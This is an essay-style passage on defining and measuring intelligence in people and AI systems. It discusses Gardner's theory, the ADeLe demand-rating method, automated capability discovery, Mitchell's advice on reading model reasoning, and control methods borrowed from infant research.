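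A definition that uses the word "benefit" again depends on values, because somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit to a machine. Carnap's own work also gives a reason to doubt that one definition is enough. He concluded that "probability" covered two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may similarly cover both learning quickly and already knowing a lot.

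### The case for a narrow definition

Carnap also used the example of fish. In everyday speech the word once covered whales and seals, but zoologists narrowed it because they could make more true generalizations about the smaller group. An animal in that group almost certainly has gills, which isn't true of every animal that swims in the sea.

A similar argument supports narrow definitions of intelligence. If every skill counts as intelligence, calling an applicant intelligent means only that she is good at something, which doesn't tell an employer whether she can learn bookkeeping. A claim is testable only if some result would count against it, so a useful measure has to exclude something. The general factor, g, excludes a great deal, and tests of it predict success in job training fairly well.

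This is a strong defence, but it depends on whether the abilities outside the definition still get attention. Zoologists kept studying whales after they stopped calling them fish. A narrow definition of intelligence does little harm if the excluded abilities have their own names, tests and funding, but more if a school or an AI company cares only about abilities labelled "intelligence".

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

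The psychologist Howard Gardner counted more abilities as intelligence. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences, and he later added an eighth. The eight are linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, and the abilities to understand other people, understand oneself and recognise patterns in nature. He argued that they are relatively independent, so a person's level in one does little to predict their level in the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on him when they say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people.

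Most of the evidence is against the idea that Gardner's eight intelligences are independent. Part of that evidence is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) tested Gardner's theory more directly by giving 200 adults two tests for each intelligence. Scores on the tests of language, logic, spatial ability, nature and understanding other people all depended substantially on a general factor. Scores on some of the other tests, especially those of bodily skill, depended on it much less.

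Gardner objected that such tests mostly measure language and logic, whatever their subject. That is a reasonable worry about, say, a written test of social understanding, which will favour good readers. But his supporters would then need to build better tests and show that scores on them are nearly independent. If they reject every test that finds a correlation, the theory predicts nothing, because no result could show it to be wrong.

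Gardner was right that testers had neglected some abilities, as the research on spatial ability and the talent searches also showed. A teacher can value music and movement without believing that they are independent of other abilities. The failure of Gardner's theory weakens one of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's arguments, but their case about AI doesn't depend on the theory, because abilities needn't correlate in machines as they do in people.

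### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that begins by rating each question in a benchmark on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a description and three example questions for each level.

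In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on final ratings. GPT-4o's average agreement with those ratings was 0.86, on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good.

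Zhou and colleagues then turned each model's answers into ability scores. For knowledge of natural science, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher. They plotted the share a model got right at each level of that demand, fitted a curve, and found the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3. The model had answered 62% of these questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would have stayed at 4.3 because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, regardless of how many questions the level contains.

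Some of the scales help researchers avoid misreading a score. A model may often fail an exercise of ten easy sums if it must get all ten right to pass. The rating for time helps to separate this problem from a lack of mathematical ability. The rating for unusualness flags questions that the model may have seen in training, and another rating covers how easily somebody could guess the answer.

The ratings also exposed gaps in existing benchmarks, most of which required no understanding of other minds and no spatial reasoning. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks measured with what their designers said they measured. Nine did not adequately measure any of the abilities their designers had claimed, by the team's standard. That standard is strict because it requires questions that cover a wide range of difficulty.

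The team points out that factor analysis detects an ability only if the systems under study differ in it. If every model can follow a simple sentence, or none can remember yesterday's conversation, their scores on that ability won't differ, and no factor will appear. Fixed scales are more attractive in this respect because they can still measure such abilities, provided that some questions demand them.

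### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by using them to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and compared them with predictions from two methods that used the wording of the questions.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
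|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of each question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based only on a model's average score would get 0.5 in every column, because they give every question the same chance of success. The results for new benchmarks are the best evidence that ADeLe measures something real, since a pattern peculiar to the old questions would not help predict success on new ones. However, these are also ADeLe's weakest results, and the figure for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell to 0.71.

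In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried other ways of classifying the questions. On familiar tasks, Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, scored 0.66. GPT-4o's ratings of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, scored 0.73. So a single difficulty rating provided about two-thirds of ADeLe's improvement over guessing, and the detailed scales provided the rest. These results suggest that the initial choice of scales matters a fair amount, although the ADeLe Team suggests it isn't very important if researchers then test how well the scales predict.

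The method is fairly cheap to use once the ratings exist. The nearly 290,000 ratings are a one-time expense, but each new model's answers add to it. A much smaller set of questions gives almost the same ability profiles. Training the predictor takes about four seconds per model on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model in the table.

ADeLe can still miss any ability outside its scales or absent from its questions. Its first version covers only text and has few questions hard enough for the best models of early 2025. The scales also describe what people find demanding, so they could give a rating near zero to something that people hardly notice but a strange intelligence may struggle with, such as counting the letters in a word. The scales don't cover what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, though *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026)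 uses the ratings to study such tendencies.

### Having one model invent tests for another

ADeLe rates questions that people have already chosen. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model invent new ones. One model, the "scientist", tests another, the "subject", which can be the same model. The process runs in a loop:

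1. The scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new kind of task, writes the instructions and the scoring rule as a computer program, checks them for errors and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The program scores answers that can only be right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the others.
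5. The task joins the collection, and the loop starts again.

A task the subject consistently solves counts as a discovered ability, and one it consistently fails counts as a weakness. With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks, from logic puzzles to interpreting legal texts, at about 10 cents each. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search was not exhausted.

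Lu and colleagues guarded against false discoveries by asking people to check the tasks and the scoring. The people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with theirs at 0.86 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic scoring passed bad answers more often than it failed good ones, which, combined with the F1 score, implies that people would have rejected more than 14% of the answers it passed.

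Lu and colleagues present one task as a surprising success in spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view was a square 4 units high with a 3-unit triangle on top, for a total of 7 units, but the side view was only 5 units high. Front and side views of the same object must have the same height, so the question was faulty. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid, 3 units from base to apex, with a total height of 5. No pyramid can have both heights, so the answer was wrong and should not have been counted as a success.

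They present another task as a puzzling failure to follow simple instructions. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence about a fox and a lazy dog, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which was one reasonable reading of ambiguous instructions. A person would probably have written "Cat", but a case-sensitive program would have given the same answer as GPT-4o, because the sentence no longer contained "dog" in lower case after the second step.

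The search also depends on what the scientist judges interesting. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took that role, it produced 2,873 tasks for the same subject, many of them more abstract, such as problems in "quantum-inspired" biology. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. They also found that repeated runs with the same scientist gave similar collections of tasks. The results are reproducible, but running the search again is unlikely to reveal what the first run missed.

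An ability beyond the judge's own is even harder to find. The automatic scores matched human scores least closely on very difficult tasks, where a surprising ability would be most valuable. The experiments also covered only single text replies, so they couldn't show what a model does over a long project.

Testing one model at a time can hide abilities too. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out that tests of single drones reveal little about what a swarm can do together. The same could apply to a team of AI agents that divide up a job.

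### Reading the whole attempt

Marking an answer right or wrong records very little of what a system did. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recommends that a researcher whose model scores 88% study the 12% it got wrong. Checking how the model got the other 88% right can also be useful.

Mitchell's group tested people and three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles that each involve one basic idea, such as inside and outside. The group asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini based its rule on the colours' code numbers, which people were not shown.

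Checking the rules as well as the grids can reverse a comparison between a model and a person. Suppose the model gets 80% of the grids right and the person gets 70%. If the model gives the intended rule for 70% of its correct grids and the person does so for 90% of theirs, the model gets both the grid and the rule right on 56% of the puzzles and the person on 63%.

An unintended rule isn't always worse than the intended one. If a rule fits all the examples and keeps working on new grids, rejecting it because no person would have thought of it is a form of anthropocentric bias. New puzzles in which the intended and unintended rules give different answers would be better evidence than the testers' opinion of either rule.

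The written rules also revealed abilities the scores had missed. Models working from pictures sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the grid's size. Records can also contain things that nobody set out to test, such as Claude 3 Opus's remark that it might be in a test.

One person who spent ten minutes carefully reading each answer would need about 2,700 hours to read a model's answers to all of ADeLe's questions. ARC Prize used AI tools to sort through its game recordings first, which saves time, but the tools may overlook something important.

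Readers can also find patterns that aren't there, or believe an explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Mitchell's group checked this by comparing each rule with the grid the model had drawn. The rule nearly always described the grid, even when both were wrong. This is decent evidence that the rule was related to the answer, though a model could still draw the grid first and explain it afterwards.

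A stronger check is to turn a suspected pattern into a prediction and test it. *Embers of Autoregression*, a study that Mitchell discusses, predicted that GPT-4 would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely string of words, even if the task was otherwise the same, because the model learned by predicting text. The study found that it did do worse in those cases.

Even a perfect reader sees only what the system wrote down while doing the tasks somebody set. If a model never has to negotiate, for example, the record won't show how well it negotiates.

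### Controls from research on infants

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow more methods from people who study babies and animals, because those subjects can't explain what they are thinking. She says researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in a machine, test other explanations for its success, and vary the questions. She also recommends that they investigate how it reaches its answers, separate competence from performance, and publish negative results.

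Her main example is a 2007 study of whether babies prefer helpful characters. Babies watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either shape, nearly all chose the helper. The experimenters also ran controls to rule out simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

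In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top in the scene with the helpful character, but not in the scene with the unhelpful one. When they moved the bounce to the unhelpful character's scene, the babies preferred that character instead. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each character equally often. This looked like another Clever Hans, with babies responding to a cue the experimenters had overlooked.

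J. K. Hamlin, the original study's first author, responded in 2015 with further experiments, which suggested that small changes in Scarf's version might have stopped the babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. If so, the control had hidden the ability it was meant to test. In 2024, a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. This is strong evidence against the original result, but it doesn't show that babies have no social understanding.

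Controls can also reveal an ability that a bad test missed. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that these babies do know, but may forget the toy or be unable to plan the movements needed to reach it. Looking for such obstacles means being sceptical of a subject's failures as well as its successes.

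These methods are the best protection against false discoveries, but a control can only test a claim that somebody has already made, so it won't help researchers decide where to look for new abilities. Testing can also be very slow. The dispute over the helpful triangle took 17 years, and most AI models go out of use much sooner than that.

A laboratory could save time by using an automated search to find ideas and then reading the records of the most surprising results. Reading the records would probably have been enough to reject the pyramid with two heights. The laboratory could then run careful controls on the few findings that would change a decision, such as whether to release a model.
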